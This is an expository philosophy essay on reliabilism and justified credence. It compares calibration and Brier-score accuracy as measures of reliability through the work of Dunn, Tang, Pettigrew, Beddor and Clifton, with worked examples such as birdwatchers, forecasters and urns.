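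Coherence can't be what makes someone an expert, because coherent credences can be very inaccurate. A man who has a credence of 1 that the moon is made of cheese and 0 that it isn't has coherent credences, but his total Brier penalty is 2, the worst possible. A geologist has a credence of 0.01 that the moon is made of cheese and, through a slip, 0.98 that it isn't. Her credences are incoherent, so other credences dominate them, meaning that those credences are more accurate whether or not the moon is made of cheese. But her total penalty is only 0.0005.

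Another of Pettigrew's arguments would count against the man's initial certainty. It assumes that people with no evidence should choose the credences whose worst possible result is least bad, which means being equally confident in every possibility. But this rule is so cautious that someone who always followed it would refuse a bet that pays £1 billion if the sun rises tomorrow and costs £1 if it doesn't. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Christopher Meacham also doubts that the different rules of choice behind the accuracy arguments are compatible. Even if Pettigrew's argument succeeds, equal confidence is only a starting point for someone without evidence, and an expert should know more than that.

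To identify experts, we need to know how accurate their credences are, but "accurate" can mean three different things. Suppose it rains on nine in ten days with a certain kind of sky, but one such day stays dry. Ruth had a credence of 0.9 in rain that day because she knew this record, and Sam had a credence of 0.1 because he wanted to have a picnic.

| Brier score | Ruth | Sam |
|---|---|---|
| Actual score that day | 0.81 | 0.01 |
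| Score each expected for their own credence | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Average over similar days | 0.09 | 0.73 |

Sam was more accurate that day, but only by luck. Their expected scores don't distinguish them, because each calculated the expectation from their own credence and would have expected the other to score 0.73. Ruth does better only in average accuracy over similar days, which depends on the world as well as on her opinions.

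The accuracy-first theorems use the first two standards. Dominance arguments compare actual accuracy in every possible situation, and the argument for conditionalization uses a person's own expectations. A theory of expertise needs something closer to the third standard, as Goldman's theory of justified belief does. For the same reason, Pettigrew and Beddor don't rely on a person's own expectations when they use accuracy in reliabilist theories. But a scoring rule can't determine which days count as similar. If Sam's method consisted of predicting dry weather whenever he wanted a picnic, the relevant days might include many with clear skies, and his average score could be much better than 0.73.

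## Calibration or accuracy as the measure of a reliable process

A reliabilist who judges a process by how well it does over many similar cases still has to decide what to measure. One option is to average the Brier scores of its credences and treat a lower average as greater reliability. This seems the natural replacement for the truth-ratio, because a credence can't be true but can be closer to or further from the truth. Dunn argues instead that reliability is calibration. Tang criticizes both standards, and Beddor defends a version of the accuracy standard that avoids some of these criticisms.

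### Dunn's argument against average accuracy

Dunn compares a process that gives every proposition a credence of 0.6 with one that gives every proposition 0.9. Their average Brier scores depend on how many of the propositions are true.

| Share of propositions that are true | Always 0.6 | Always 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| 90% | 0.18 | 0.09 |

If 60 percent of the propositions are true, the best credence to give to all of them is 0.6, which scores 0.24. If 90 percent are true, the best is 0.9, which scores 0.09. So even when both processes produce the right credence for their propositions, the one that produces 0.6 comes out much less reliable. Dunn thinks a process with middling credences should be able to reach any level of reliability that a more confident one can.

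The process that assigns credence 0.6 also has a better Brier score when 90 percent of its propositions are true than when 60 percent are. By the Brier standard, it is therefore more reliable when its credences are too low than when they are calibrated.

Dunn supports the demand for equal treatment with an example about full beliefs. One process produces beliefs such as "it will be cloudy today", and another produces beliefs such as "it will be cloudy or over 70 degrees today". The second kind of belief is less informative, but nobody thinks this prevents the process that produces it from being highly reliable. Similarly, a credence of 0.6 is less informative than one of 0.9, but Dunn sees no reason to call the process that produces it less reliable.

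In his main example, a birdwatcher who sees a blue patch in a tree forms a credence of 0.95 that there is a blue jay, and 95 percent of blue patches are blue jays. When the patch is red, the same birdwatcher forms a credence of 0.7 that there is a cardinal. Red patches are less informative because some are berries, and only 70 percent are cardinals. A more timid birdwatcher who sees a blue patch forms a credence of only 0.6 that there is a blue jay.

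| Process | Credence | Share true | Average Brier score | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue jays | 0.95 | 95% | 0.0475 | 0 |
| Cardinals | 0.7 | 70% | 0.21 | 0 |
| Blue jays, timid | 0.6 | 95% | 0.17 | 0.1225 |

Lower scores are better in both columns. By the Brier standard, the timid process is more reliable than the cardinal process, so a reliabilist would have to say that its credences are better justified. Dunn finds this absurd. The birdwatcher who says 0.7 about cardinals is making the best possible use of a red patch, while the timid one is making poor use of a blue patch and scores better only because blue patches are such strong evidence. By the calibration score, the cardinal process is the more reliable of the two.

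Dunn argues that keeping the Brier standard and concluding that reliability has little to do with justification would refute reliabilism too easily. The usual objections to reliabilism are that nobody can say which process produced a belief, or that people may not know how reliable their own processes are. Neither applies here, since we can suppose that the processes are clearly specified and that both birdwatchers understand them perfectly.

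A person with weak evidence can respond by lowering their credence, as the birdwatcher does with red patches, so it seems wrong to say that weak evidence leaves no well-justified credence to adopt. This is a reason not to simply accept that the cardinal credences are poorly justified, in the way that a person with bad eyesight and a bad memory may have few justified beliefs. The cases differ because someone who can form only full beliefs can adjust to weak evidence only by holding no belief.

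Dunn also denies that a different scoring rule would help. The logarithmic score gives the same ranking, with 0.53 for the timid process and 0.61 for the cardinal process. He slightly overstates the point, because a strictly proper rule with nearly all its weight on decisions with thresholds near 0.95 would rank the cardinal process above the timid one. But the general complaint still holds, because under every strictly proper rule a process that is always certain and always right scores better than any process with middling credences, however well these match the frequencies.

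### The lying professor

Dunn identifies the reliability of a process with its calibration score. He calculates a single score from the credences the process actually produces and those it would produce in nearby situations that don't occur.

He uses an example to explain why the possible cases matter. Each day, a professor lies to every odd-numbered student who asks a question and tells the truth to every even-numbered one. Jane often asks the professor questions and believes the answers. By luck, she has always been an even-numbered visitor, so all the beliefs she has formed this way are true. Her process still isn't reliable, because she could easily have arrived one place earlier or later.

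If Jane is certain of every answer, her actual calibration score is a perfect 0. But in nearby situations where she arrives at a different time, about half the answers would be false. Over those cases, her score would be about (0.5 − 1)², or 0.25. If she knew the professor's habit but not her place in the queue, a credence of 0.5 in each answer would be reliable.

The result depends on what we allow to vary. Dunn keeps the process the same, so we don't ask what would happen if Jane questioned other students instead. He also keeps non-accidental patterns, such as laws of nature and the professor's habit of alternating. He varies accidents, such as Jane's place in the queue. He admits that the distinction is vague, although some cases are clear. For example, if everyone in a coffee shop is an only child, that is normally an accident, but not if a club for only children is meeting there.

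Dunn uses this distinction to answer Goldman's objection about a person, whom Dunn calls Lisa, who gives every proposition a credence of 0.7. If 70 percent of her propositions are true only by accident, that figure will change as she forms new opinions and drops old ones, and it would be different in nearby situations. Her credences then match the frequency only for the moment, so they are not reliable.

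The answer doesn't cover every version of the case. Suppose Lisa gets all her opinions from a gossip magazine whose stories are true 70 percent of the time because of how its editors work. Then the frequency is stable, and a credence of 0.7 in every story is perfectly reliable on Dunn's account. This is less troubling than Goldman's original case if Lisa cannot tell the true stories from the false ones. But if some stories are plainly ridiculous, she should believe them less firmly than the others.

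Dunn accepts that someone who assigns credence 0.5 to every proposition and its negation is perfectly reliable, because she is calibrated in every possible situation. He compares her to a person who sees a tiger running towards him and believes only that a tiger either is or isn't running towards him. That belief is bound to be true, but it gives him no reason to run.

### Ignoring today's weather data

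Tang objects to calibration with the case of a forecaster who knows that it rains on 20 percent of days in her city. Every morning she gives rain a credence of 0.2 without looking at the latest weather data, and she is perfectly calibrated. Appealing to nearby situations doesn't answer the objection, because the long-run frequency is no accident.

Tang agrees that someone's credence of 0.2 in rain on Wednesday may be justified if she knows only the long-run frequency. But if she receives strong evidence of rain and ignores it, the same credence no longer seems justified. Epistemologists generally think that new evidence can defeat justification in this way, yet the calibration of her process does not change.

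Her credence might still seem right in some way, since 0.2 seems better than 0.1. Tang grants this and concludes that calibration is a good quality in a process but isn't enough to justify the credences it produces.

The average Brier score is worse for a forecaster who ignores useful data, even if she is perfectly calibrated. Suppose the latest data would divide the days into two equal groups, with rain on 36 percent of the days in one and 4 percent in the other. A forecaster who used the data and gave credences of 0.36 and 0.04 would have an average Brier score of about 0.134, while one who ignored the data and always gave 0.2 would have a score of 0.16, although both would have a calibration score of 0.

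Dunn considers a similar objection about his two processes for judging swollen fingers. He suggests that a doctor who could use either would be more justified in using the one that also responds to pain, because it uses more of the evidence. He recognizes that this makes the connection between reliability and justification more complicated than simple reliabilism allows, but points out that full beliefs raise the same difficulty. A person might hear from a neighbor that it is raining and read on a website that it is dry, and both sources might be reliable. Reliabilists need a further principle to say what this person should believe.

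The reply protects calibration as an account of reliability, but it concedes Tang's main point that the forecaster can have an unjustified credence even when the process is perfectly reliable in Dunn's sense.

### The burglar alarm

Another objection is that people choosing between processes often have good reason to choose the less calibrated one. Dunn imagines someone designing a security system. One detector produces a credence of 0.6 that there is a burglar in response to a certain sound, and a burglar is present 60 percent of the times that sound occurs. Another produces a credence of 0.96 in response to a certain shadow, and a burglar is present 95 percent of the times that shadow appears.

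The sound detector is perfectly calibrated, while the shadow detector has a calibration score of 0.0001. Yet most people would rather have the shadow detector, because it gives far fewer false alarms. Its average Brier score is about 0.048, compared with 0.24 for the sound detector.

Dunn notes that the choice also depends on how often burglars make the sound or cast the shadow. If nearly every burglar makes the sound but only one in fifty casts the shadow, the shadow detector would miss almost every burglary. Neither score reflects this, because both cover only the occasions when a detector responds.

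He answers the objection by saying that reliability is only one merit of a process. The shadow detector is slightly less reliable but much better at discriminating, which is why people want it. He again compares the case with full beliefs. Suppose one test shows that a patient's finger is "broken or jammed" and another that it is "broken", and each is right 90 percent of the time. Doctors would learn more from the second test, but the tests are equally reliable. The comparison is persuasive about what "reliable" means. It also means that someone deciding whose forecasts to use needs to know more than how reliable the forecasts are.

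If calibration measures neither closeness to the truth nor usefulness, readers may wonder why it matters. Dunn answers partly with the case of a juror who wants to rely on a witness only if the witness's opinion is justified. The witness is 60 percent confident that the attacker had brown hair. By the Brier standard, opinions like this tend to be less justified than more confident ones. But 60 percent might be exactly the right confidence for someone who saw the attacker briefly in poor light, and the juror needs a standard that allows for this.

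Dunn also gives a more technical reason, which concerns uncertain evidence. In the usual Bayesian theory, people become certain of their evidence and then adjust their other credences. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed a version in which evidence itself can be uncertain, so that a glimpse of an object might raise someone's credence that it is square to only 0.7. This version needs a criterion for which uncertain impressions count as evidence, and Dunn suggests that they might be the ones that come from reliable processes. Average accuracy would be a poor test of reliability here, because it would favor impressions that produce near certainty.

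Calibration also seems to reward people for not trying, since anyone can guarantee a perfect score by giving 0.5 to every proposition and its negation. Dunn replies that if a person thinks 80 percent of the propositions to which she now gives 0.8 are true, and 20 percent of those to which she gives 0.2, she won't expect switching to 0.5 to improve her calibration. But few people are certain that they are perfectly calibrated, and anyone with doubts would expect a small improvement. Dunn's better reply is that after the switch her credences would no longer discriminate between true and false propositions, which again shows that calibration can't be the only thing she should want.

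### Whether a credence of 0.6 can be perfect

Tang's objection to the Brier standard resembles Dunn's but concerns perfect justification. A process that ever produces a credence other than 0 or 1 has an average Brier score above 0. If a lower average means better justification, none of its credences can be perfectly justified. Yet someone who sees only the silhouette of what might be a horse seems to do nothing wrong by being moderately confident that it is a horse.

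A defender of the Brier standard could reply that knowing everything is the ideal and that anything less is a defect. Tang responds with a comparison from decision theory, which distinguishes the choice that actually turns out best from the rational choice, the one with the best expected result. A person can choose perfectly rationally and still be unlucky. Likewise, a credence of 1 in every truth may be the ideal, but a lower credence can still be perfectly justified.

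The defender could instead compare a process only with other available processes. A credence would then be perfectly justified if no available process had a better average score. Tang argues that this makes perfect justification either too hard or too easy to achieve, depending on what "available" means.

If "possible" means logically, physically or biologically possible, the standard is too strict. Nothing in logic, physics or biology seems to rule out a process that gives 1 to every truth and 0 to every falsehood, so no credence between 0 and 1 could be perfectly justified.

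If it means that the person can use the process, the standard is too lax. Tang imagines someone who knows that if p is true then q is true, and also knows that q is false. It follows that p is false, but this person can't make that inference and remains in doubt about p. The doubt isn't perfectly justified, even if the person can use no better process. Counting every process that someone in the community can use doesn't solve the problem, because the doubt would be no better justified if nobody in the community could make the inference.

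Beddor offers a different restriction, taken from Greaves and Wallace. A process is available only if it produces the same credences whenever the person learns the same thing, which rules out omniscience. If a horse and a cow can produce the same silhouette, a person who sees it must have the same credence that the animal is a horse in both situations. The most accurate credence is then the share of such situations in which it is a horse.

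Tang had anticipated a proposal to define availability by a person's evidence. He objected that it would need an account of which credences fit the evidence, and that a reliabilist who had one could use it directly, without the Brier score. Beddor's restriction seems to avoid this objection because it requires only that the same evidence lead to the same credence. The scoring rule then determines which credence is best.

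In Beddor's example, it is raining in half of the relevant situations, and looking out of the window gives the right impression 90 percent of the time. Someone who hasn't looked should have a credence of 0.5. Someone who looks can move to 0.9 or 0.1, depending on what they see, which gives an average Brier score of 0.09, or stay at 0.5, which gives a score of 0.25. Staying at 0.5 is perfectly calibrated but less accurate than the best available process.

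This version also avoids the absurd result about birds if we compare each process with the best use of the same evidence. The cardinal process has an average score of 0.21, and no other response to a red patch would do better. The timid process scores 0.17, but the best response to a blue patch scores 0.0475. The difference, 0.1225, equals the timid process's calibration score because the two responses group the cases in the same way and differ only in the credence they assign.

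A person can be perfectly calibrated while ignoring evidence that would make her credences more accurate. Tang's forecaster has a perfect calibration score of 0, but her average Brier score is about 0.026 worse than it would be if she used the latest data. A person can also be perfectly calibrated with incoherent credences, as was the forecaster who thought "rain, snow or hail" less likely than "rain or snow", but Beddor proves that the most accurate credences over any finite set of situations are always coherent.

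Beddor's account is still open to part of Tang's objection. It requires people to do only as well as they can, and Beddor allows that limited memory or reasoning can lower this requirement. The person who can't follow the argument about p and q might therefore have a justified credence, although Beddor would add that it falls short of the ideal. This standard may be fair to someone who is doing their best, but it would be a poor test of expertise, because a forecaster with bad judgment could meet it if they were incapable of doing better.

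### A process that gives 10 percent

Suppose a process assigns a credence of 0.10 to each of many possible disasters. If a share r of them happen, its average Brier score is 0.81r + 0.01(1 − r), or 0.01 + 0.8r.

| Share of disasters that happen | Average Brier score | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2% | 0.026 | 0.0064 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.17 | 0.01 |

By the raw Brier standard, a process with credences of 10 percent is most reliable when none of the disasters happen, even though its credences are then all too high. Its Brier score is nine times worse when exactly 10 percent of the disasters happen. The calibration score is best at that frequency, as it should be.

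This is an objection to comparing Brier scores across different sets of questions. On the same questions, a forecaster who raised false alarms would score worse than a rival who didn't. If none of the disasters happened, a forecaster who gave each of them 10 percent would score 0.01, while a rival who gave each 1 percent would score 0.0001.

The standards can also disagree about processes that answer the same questions. Suppose 100 of 1,000 possible disasters happen. A uniform process assigns each one a probability of 10 percent. A selective process assigns 50 percent to each of 200 disasters, of which 80 happen, and 5 percent to each of the other 800, of which 20 happen.

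| | Uniform | Selective |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration score | 0 | 0.0025 |
| Average Brier score | 0.09 | 0.07 |

On Dunn's account, the uniform process is more reliable, though less discriminating. By the accuracy standard, the selective process is better, despite its exaggerated credences. It would also be more useful to someone who could prevent any disaster for a fifth of what the damage would cost. This person would take no precautions if they relied on the uniform process, but would take 200 if they relied on the selective one. Those precautions would cost as much as 40 disasters and prevent 80.

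Whether the uniform process's credence of 0.10 is justified depends on what information was available to it. If the information that the selective process used was available, Tang and Beddor would both fault the uniform process for not using that evidence. If it wasn't, 0.10 may have been the best credence the process could produce, and its worse Brier score would be due to a lack of information rather than a misuse of it.

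Some people give a range, such as 5 to 20 percent, instead of a single number. Tang considers how reliabilists might judge such opinions in *Reliabilism and Imprecise Credences*. A simple extension of calibration would count a range as calibrated if the frequency of truths among the propositions given that range falls inside it. But if half of those propositions are true, ranges of 40 to 60 percent and 10 to 90 percent both pass this test. A forecaster could guarantee passing by always giving a range of 0 to 100 percent.

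## Reliability relative to the forecaster's grounds

A perfectly calibrated forecaster can still have an unjustified credence if she ignored some of her evidence. Tang thinks that theories based on calibration or average accuracy go wrong because they give too little weight to the evidence behind each credence. David Hume wrote in 1748 that a wise man "proportions his belief to the evidence", and Tang tries to explain in reliabilist terms what the right proportion is.

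### Matching the probability given the ground

Tang borrows the idea of a ground from the reliabilist William Alston. A ground is the experience, memory, belief or other mental state that a person bases a credence on. In Tang's first version of the theory, a credence of x in a proposition is justified if x is close to the objective probability that the proposition is true, given that the person bases the credence on that ground. A closer match means better justification. If someone's only ground is the knowledge that it rains on 90 percent of days, a credence of 0.8 in rain is better justified than one of 0.51, and 0.9 is better still.

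Tang rejects a simpler theory on which credences must match the objective probabilities of the propositions themselves, whatever the person's grounds. In Tang's counterexample, Jack knowingly says something true 60 percent of the time and something false the other 40 percent. Suppose he makes 100 statements about the past to a listener who knows this habit and nothing else about the subject. The listener seems justified in having a credence of 0.6 in each statement. But if the objective probability of each statement is already 1 or 0, each credence is off by at least 0.4, so none of them is justified on the simpler theory. They are justified on Tang's theory, because 60 percent of what Jack asserts is true.

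Under the simpler theory, it would also be a mistake for a forecaster to be certain of an outcome they could foresee. If a fair coin has a 0.5 chance of landing heads and the forecaster foresees heads, their certainty doesn't match that chance. Tang's theory allows the certainty because the probability of heads given what the forecaster knows is 1.

Tang uses "objective probability" to mean a hypothetical frequency, which is how often the proposition would be true across many similar cases in which someone forms a similar credence on a similar ground. He avoids chances because, on some prominent views, every chance in a deterministic universe is 1 or 0, so no credence in between could be justified there. He also avoids logical probability, which is supposed to measure how strongly one proposition supports another. If that just means how confident a rational person would be, the theory would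 explain justification in terms of itself.

### Ignoring part of the evidence

Suppose someone seems to see an elephant and becomes nearly certain that one is there. Experiences like this are usually accurate, but the person is ignoring a memory of taking a drug that causes hallucinations of elephants. Under Tang's first version, the credence is justified because only the ground the person used counts.

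Tang considers requiring people to use all their relevant grounds, but "relevant" would seem to mean "bearing on whether the credence is justified", which is circular. Requiring them to use every ground, relevant or not, would be too demanding, since nobody consults every memory before forming an opinion. He instead adds a second condition, that the person must not have a more inclusive ground on which the objective probability differs noticeably from the credence. The experience and the memory together are a more inclusive ground than the experience alone, and they make an elephant unlikely.

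*What is justified credence?* illustrates the same problem with an urn of 100 numbered balls, half of them white. Someone draws a ball and sees that it is white and numbered 73, but forms a credence of 0.5 that ball 73 is white by responding only to the number. This credence matches the probability given the number, since half the balls are white, but not the probability given everything the person can see.

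Pettigrew then shows that Tang's second condition can treat people with the same information differently. Someone has rolled a fair die, and two people each have a credence of 0.5 that the number is even, based only on the die's fairness. A friend who has seen the die tells the first person that the number is less than 4 and, separately, that it is greater than 1. The friend tells the second person only that it is 2 or 3.

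| Ground | Possible numbers | Probability of an even number |
|---|---|---|
| The die is fair | 1 to 6 | 0.5 |
| Fair, and less than 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 0.33 |
| Fair, and greater than 1 | 2 to 6 | 0.6 |
| Fair, and either 2 or 3 | 2, 3 | 0.5 |

The two people know the same things about the die, but Tang's condition makes a credence of 0.5 justified only for the second. The first person has all four grounds, and the middle two don't support that credence. The second has only the first and last grounds.

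Pettigrew responds by distinguishing two kinds of justification. A credence is doxastically justified if it matches the probability given the ground the person used. It is propositionally justified if it matches the probability given the person's most inclusive ground. The two people's credences about the die are justified in both ways, but the credence of 0.5 about ball 73 is only doxastically justified.

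Neither propositional nor doxastic justification seems to be enough alone. Someone who stares at a white ball and remains undecided about its color can have a doxastically justified credence, and someone who guesses the right number can have a propositionally justified one. Requiring both gives sensible results in all these cases. People may then ignore information as long as their total information would support the same credence.

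### Why Dunn's and Tang's theories largely agree

Dunn measures the reliability of a process by its calibration across actual and nearby situations, without mentioning grounds. To apply this measure to a particular credence, we need to know which process produced it, and there are usually many candidates. When someone sees a red cloth on a desk, the process might be "trust how things look" or "trust how things look, but less in bad light". The two can differ in calibration, so we need a way to choose between them. This is the generality problem, which every form of reliabilism faces.

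Pettigrew adapts a solution from the philosopher Juan Comesaña. Any theory of justification must distinguish a person who bases an opinion on the evidence from one who has the same evidence but reaches the same opinion by wishful thinking. This distinction already requires the idea of a ground, so the theory can also use grounds to identify processes. The relevant process is then "having credence x in this proposition on ground g".

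This process produces only one credence, x, so it is calibrated if the proposition is true in a share x of the nearby situations where the process operates, which are those where the person has ground g. That share is the frequency with which the proposition is true given g, which is roughly what Tang means by the proposition's objective probability. The same credences therefore meet both Dunn's standard and Tang's.

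The result depends on changing Dunn's account, which gives each process a single score even if it produces many different credences. An earlier version of *What is justified credence?* attributes Dunn's reluctance to equate reliability with justification to cases like the urn. There, one process responds only to the number on the ball, while another also responds to its color. Both are calibrated, but only the second seems to justify its credences.

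Tang's and Pettigrew's theories also differ on which propositions to count. In one of Tang's examples, Ida has a credence of 0.9 that Darwin was born in 1809 because her biology teacher said so. Tang would check how often the teacher's other claims about Darwin are true. If we counted only the claim about 1809, it would be true in every case or in none, so no credence between 0 and 1 could be calibrated. Pettigrew's definition of a process mentions a single proposition, so the two theories agree about Ida only if the definition also covers similar propositions.

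### Why a match is worth having

Even if these theories approve the right credences, they may not explain why anyone should want them. Pettigrew calls this the connection problem. A credence could match many quantities, such as the proportion of people with the same ground who have any opinion on the question. Nobody thinks matching that number is valuable, so we need a reason to value matching the objective probability.

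His answer starts from accuracy. Suppose the objective probability of a proposition, given the person's ground, is p. The expected Brier score of a credence x is then

p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = p − 2px + x² = (x − p)² + p(1 − p)

This is the calculation used to prove that the Brier score is strictly proper, except that p is now an objective probability instead of the forecaster's own opinion. The matching credence, x = p, is valuable because it minimizes the expected score and so has the highest objectively expected accuracy.

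The same is true of any other strictly proper rule. If the rule is also continuous, a credence close to p has an expected score close to the best possible, which is why an approximate match can be good enough.

Pettigrew applies the same reasoning to full beliefs. Suppose a true belief has value R, a false belief has value −W, and suspending judgment has value 0. A belief with probability p of being true then has an expected value of pR − (1 − p)W, which is positive if p is greater than W/(R + W). If a false belief is four times as bad as a true one is good, a person should believe a proposition only if its probability is above 0.8. Goldman left the threshold for a reliable process vague, and this account would derive it from the ratio of W to R.

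This answer also removes much of the conflict between calibration and accuracy that Dunn's birdwatchers illustrate, because for a fixed ground, the calibrated credence is also the most accurate on average.

However, the connection problem partly returns for expected accuracy, which we could calculate with many different probabilities. Someone who doubts the value of matching p may also doubt the value of expected accuracy calculated with p. If p is a frequency, Pettigrew can reply that the matching credence has the best average accuracy over similar cases. This is a better reason than a bare match, but it depends heavily on which cases count as similar.

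### Beddor's reliable priors

Beddor uses similar cases to combine reliabilism with Bayesianism. Bayesians agree that credences should fit together and change with new evidence in certain ways, but they disagree about which credences, called priors, a person should have before any evidence. If priors only have to be coherent, a person can justifiably start out certain that the moon is made of cheese. Beddor proposes that a prior is justified only if it is accurate enough, on average, across situations relevantly similar to the person's own.

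Suppose there are two such situations, one rainy and one sunny, and it is actually raining. A credence of 0.9 in rain is then more accurate than a credence of 0.2. But across both situations, a credence of 0.9 has a worse average Brier score, (0.01 + 0.81)/2 = 0.41, than a credence of 0.2, which has (0.64 + 0.04)/2 = 0.34. The best credence is 0.5, which has an average score of 0.25. In general, the most reliable credence in a proposition equals the share of similar situations in which the proposition is true.

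Beddor proves this for every strictly proper rule. Suppose there are n similar situations, and let u be the probability function that gives each of them 1/n. The average score of a set of credences c is

(1/n) Σ S(c, w) = Σ u(w)S(c, w)

where both sums cover the n situations w. The right-hand side is the score that u expects c to have. Because the rule is strictly proper, u expects itself to score best, so u also has the best average score.

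This standard can't apply directly to credences that people form later. Suppose someone with a credence of 0.5 that it is raining looks out of the window, sees rain and moves to 0.9. Looking outside was obviously sensible, but the new credence has a worse average score across all the similar situations, including the sunny one. Beddor therefore judges later credences by the process of updating, which can produce different credences in different situations. A person who would have moved to 0.1 after seeing sunshine is using a very accurate process.

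Greaves and Wallace proved that people expect to be most accurate if they plan to conditionalize, and Beddor applies their theorem to u instead of to a person's own credences. Among processes that always respond to the same evidence in the same way, the most reliable is conditionalizing u on that evidence. The result assumes that people learn only truths and always know what they have learned.

If a person's prior is close to u, conditionalizing it is almost as reliable as conditionalizing u. In one of Beddor's examples, someone slightly overestimates how reliable eyesight is and moves to 0.91 after seeing rain, when the best credence would be 0.9. This makes the average Brier score worse by only 0.0001.

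A bad prior can make conditionalizing worse than ignoring the evidence. Suppose it rains in half of similar situations, and looking outside gives the right impression 90 percent of the time, but someone thinks it does only 20 percent of the time. This person's credence in rain moves to 0.2 after seeing rain and to 0.8 after seeing sunshine. They expect an average Brier score of 0.16 (lower is better), but the actual average is 0.58, compared with 0.25 for staying at 0.5. Beddor advises conditionalizing a more reliable prior instead, but this person would expect following that advice to make their credences less accurate.

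So reliabilism and Bayesianism support the same update only for people whose priors are already good. Beddor also says that a later credence is justified only if the person started from a justified prior. This seems too strict for someone who begins with foolish opinions and later adopts an excellent method. On Goldman's original theory, the process that produced that person's current opinion could justify it.

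### Whether justified credences must be coherent

Beddor objects that the accounts of Dunn, Tang and Pettigrew allow people to violate Bayesian norms while having fully justified credences. Under Pettigrew's doxastic standard, this could happen in the urn case. A person could have a credence of 0.5 that ball 73 is white, based on its number, and a credence of nearly 0 that it is black, based on its color. Each credence matches the probability given its own ground, but they add up to about 0.5 instead of 1. Pettigrew's propositional standard avoids this because both credences are assessed against the same ground, but it requires only an approximate match, so it still allows small departures from coherence.

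Beddor's theory is less strict than the criticism suggests, because it treats coherence as part of the reliabilist ideal but doesn't require it of every justified credence. A person can be certain of a proposition that is true in every similar situation, and so have a perfectly reliable credence in it, while also having a credence of 0.1 in its negation. Beddor proves only that this person's credences as a whole can't be as reliable as possible. Incoherent credences can still be justified if the person is incapable of doing better.

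The link with conditionalization helps more clearly with a problem about checking one's own sources. In Jonathan Vogel's example, Roxanne reads her car's gas gauge every day, believes what it shows, and notes that the gauge was right again. After a week she concludes that the gauge is reliable, although she has never checked the tank. Each step seems to use a reliable process if the gauge is reliable. Beddor replies that Roxanne's only evidence is the readings, so her credence in the gauge's reliability should rise only as much as they support. For the same reason, nobody could establish a forecaster's accuracy by using her forecasts to determine what happened.

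### Choosing a process without knowing the probabilities

Tang's and Pettigrew's theories give conditions for a credence to be justified, but a person who doesn't know the objective probabilities can't apply those conditions directly to choose a credence. Clifton's *Reliable credence and the foundations of statistics* proposes statistical reliabilism, a version of reliabilism meant to guide people in this position. On this view, a credence is justified if it comes from whichever available method of forming credences has the lowest estimated error.

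Statisticians have several ways to estimate the error. They can specify a class of models that might describe the world and choose the method with the smallest worst-case error across them. They can also weight the models and minimize the average error, or compare how the methods performed on past cases.

In one of Clifton's examples, two friends look at flowers, state their credences that each one is a corncockle, and then check a guidebook. Suppose they record these average Brier scores:

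| | First friend | Second friend |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 flowers | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| 20 flowers in dim light | 0.21 | 0.18 |

If the next flower is in dim light, the record for dim light seems more relevant, and it favors the second friend. But it covers only half as many flowers, so the difference between the friends is more likely to be luck. Clifton concludes that a more inclusive ground does not always lead to a more reliable choice. This qualifies Tang's second condition, because an extra detail can make the true probability more informative but harder to estimate.

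Clifton similarly treats an expert's opinion as the output of a process with its own error rate. A statistician estimating an unknown quantity can combine new data with an expert's initial opinion, which usually counts for less as the data accumulate. Bayesians generally recommend including this opinion, but on Clifton's view including it improves the estimate only if the process that produced it is reliable enough.

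The drawback of this practical guidance is that justification becomes relative to the methods, models and measure of error under consideration. If all the available methods are bad, the least bad one still produces justified credences in Clifton's sense. Clifton replies that people should keep testing their models and looking for better methods. That is good advice, but a justified credence in this sense can still be very inaccurate.

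### Ranges of credence

Some evidence seems too vague to support a single number. In *Reliabilism and Imprecise Credences*, Tang discusses a case from Scott Sturgeon in which someone knows only that between 80 and 90 percent of the balls in a box are red. Sturgeon thinks this person's credence in drawing a red ball should be the whole range from 0.8 to 0.9.

Calibration doesn't explain what would justify this range, because a single frequency can't equal a range, and anyone can choose a range wide enough to contain it.

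Accuracy doesn't solve the problem. One proposed score uses the top of the range if the proposition is true and the bottom if it is false, so the range from 0 to 1 always gets a perfect score. We could add a penalty for width. Without one, a range from 0.1 to 0.9 scores 0.01 whatever happens, while a credence of 0.5 scores 0.25 (lower scores are better). The range is therefore always better than the single number if its penalty is below 0.24, and always worse if the penalty is above that. The choice between them then depends on the size of the penalty and not on the evidence, which was supposed to determine when a range is appropriate.

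Tang suggests that reliabilists can instead accept indeterminate credences. On this view, there is no fact about whether the person's credence is 0.8, 0.85 or another number between 0.8 and 0.9, and the person doesn't have a special attitude consisting of a range. Such a credence can be justified if the objective probability, given the person's ground, is indeterminate in the same way. The ground doesn't determine whether the similar cases are ones in which 80, 85 or 90 percent of the balls are red.

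The similar cases must depend on what the person knows, not on the definite share of red balls that the box actually contains. Tang defends this with an example in which a box is either 85 percent or 20 percent red. Tom, who is right 99 percent of the time, says that it is 20 percent red. The right credence in drawing a red ball is then 0.99 × 0.20 + 0.01 × 0.85, or 0.2065. That credence is justified even if Tom is wrong this time and 85 percent of the balls are red.

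### Matching by luck

A credence can match the objective probability because two mistakes cancel out. The unfinished draft *On Justified Credence* describes someone who assigns probability 0.80 to A being true and B false, and 0.01 to B being true and A false. The objective probabilities are the other way round. This person's credence that exactly one of A and B is true is 0.81, which matches the objective probability but hardly seems justified.

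In the draft's other example, a student confuses area with perimeter and calculates the area of a square with sides of length 4 by multiplying 4 by 4 because a square has four sides, which gives the right answer, 16. If the ground is simply that the sides have length 4, it guarantees the answer, so the student's near certainty matches the objective probability. But the same method gives 12 instead of 9 for sides of length 3, and 20 instead of 25 for sides of length 5. Tang can avoid approving this credence by counting other squares to which the student would apply the method, but this solution isn't available to a theory that considers only the proposition about this square.

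Similar concerns arise in work on whether credences can be knowledge. Sarah Moss argues that they can, even when the person has no full belief about an objective probability. Jason Konek adds that a credence can be knowledge only if its accuracy comes from the person's cognitive ability rather than luck. The student's answer would fail this test. These accounts require more than a match, and they fit the common idea that an expert succeeds through skill. But a theory of skill must also specify how the person would perform in other cases.

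### Which cases are similar

All these theories depend on an objective probability or a set of similar situations that they do not fully explain. This is a serious gap because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, much of reliabilism's appeal comes from its promise to explain justification without relying on other unexplained epistemic notions. A theory that defined "similar" as "similar in the ways a reasonable person would consider relevant" would break that promise.

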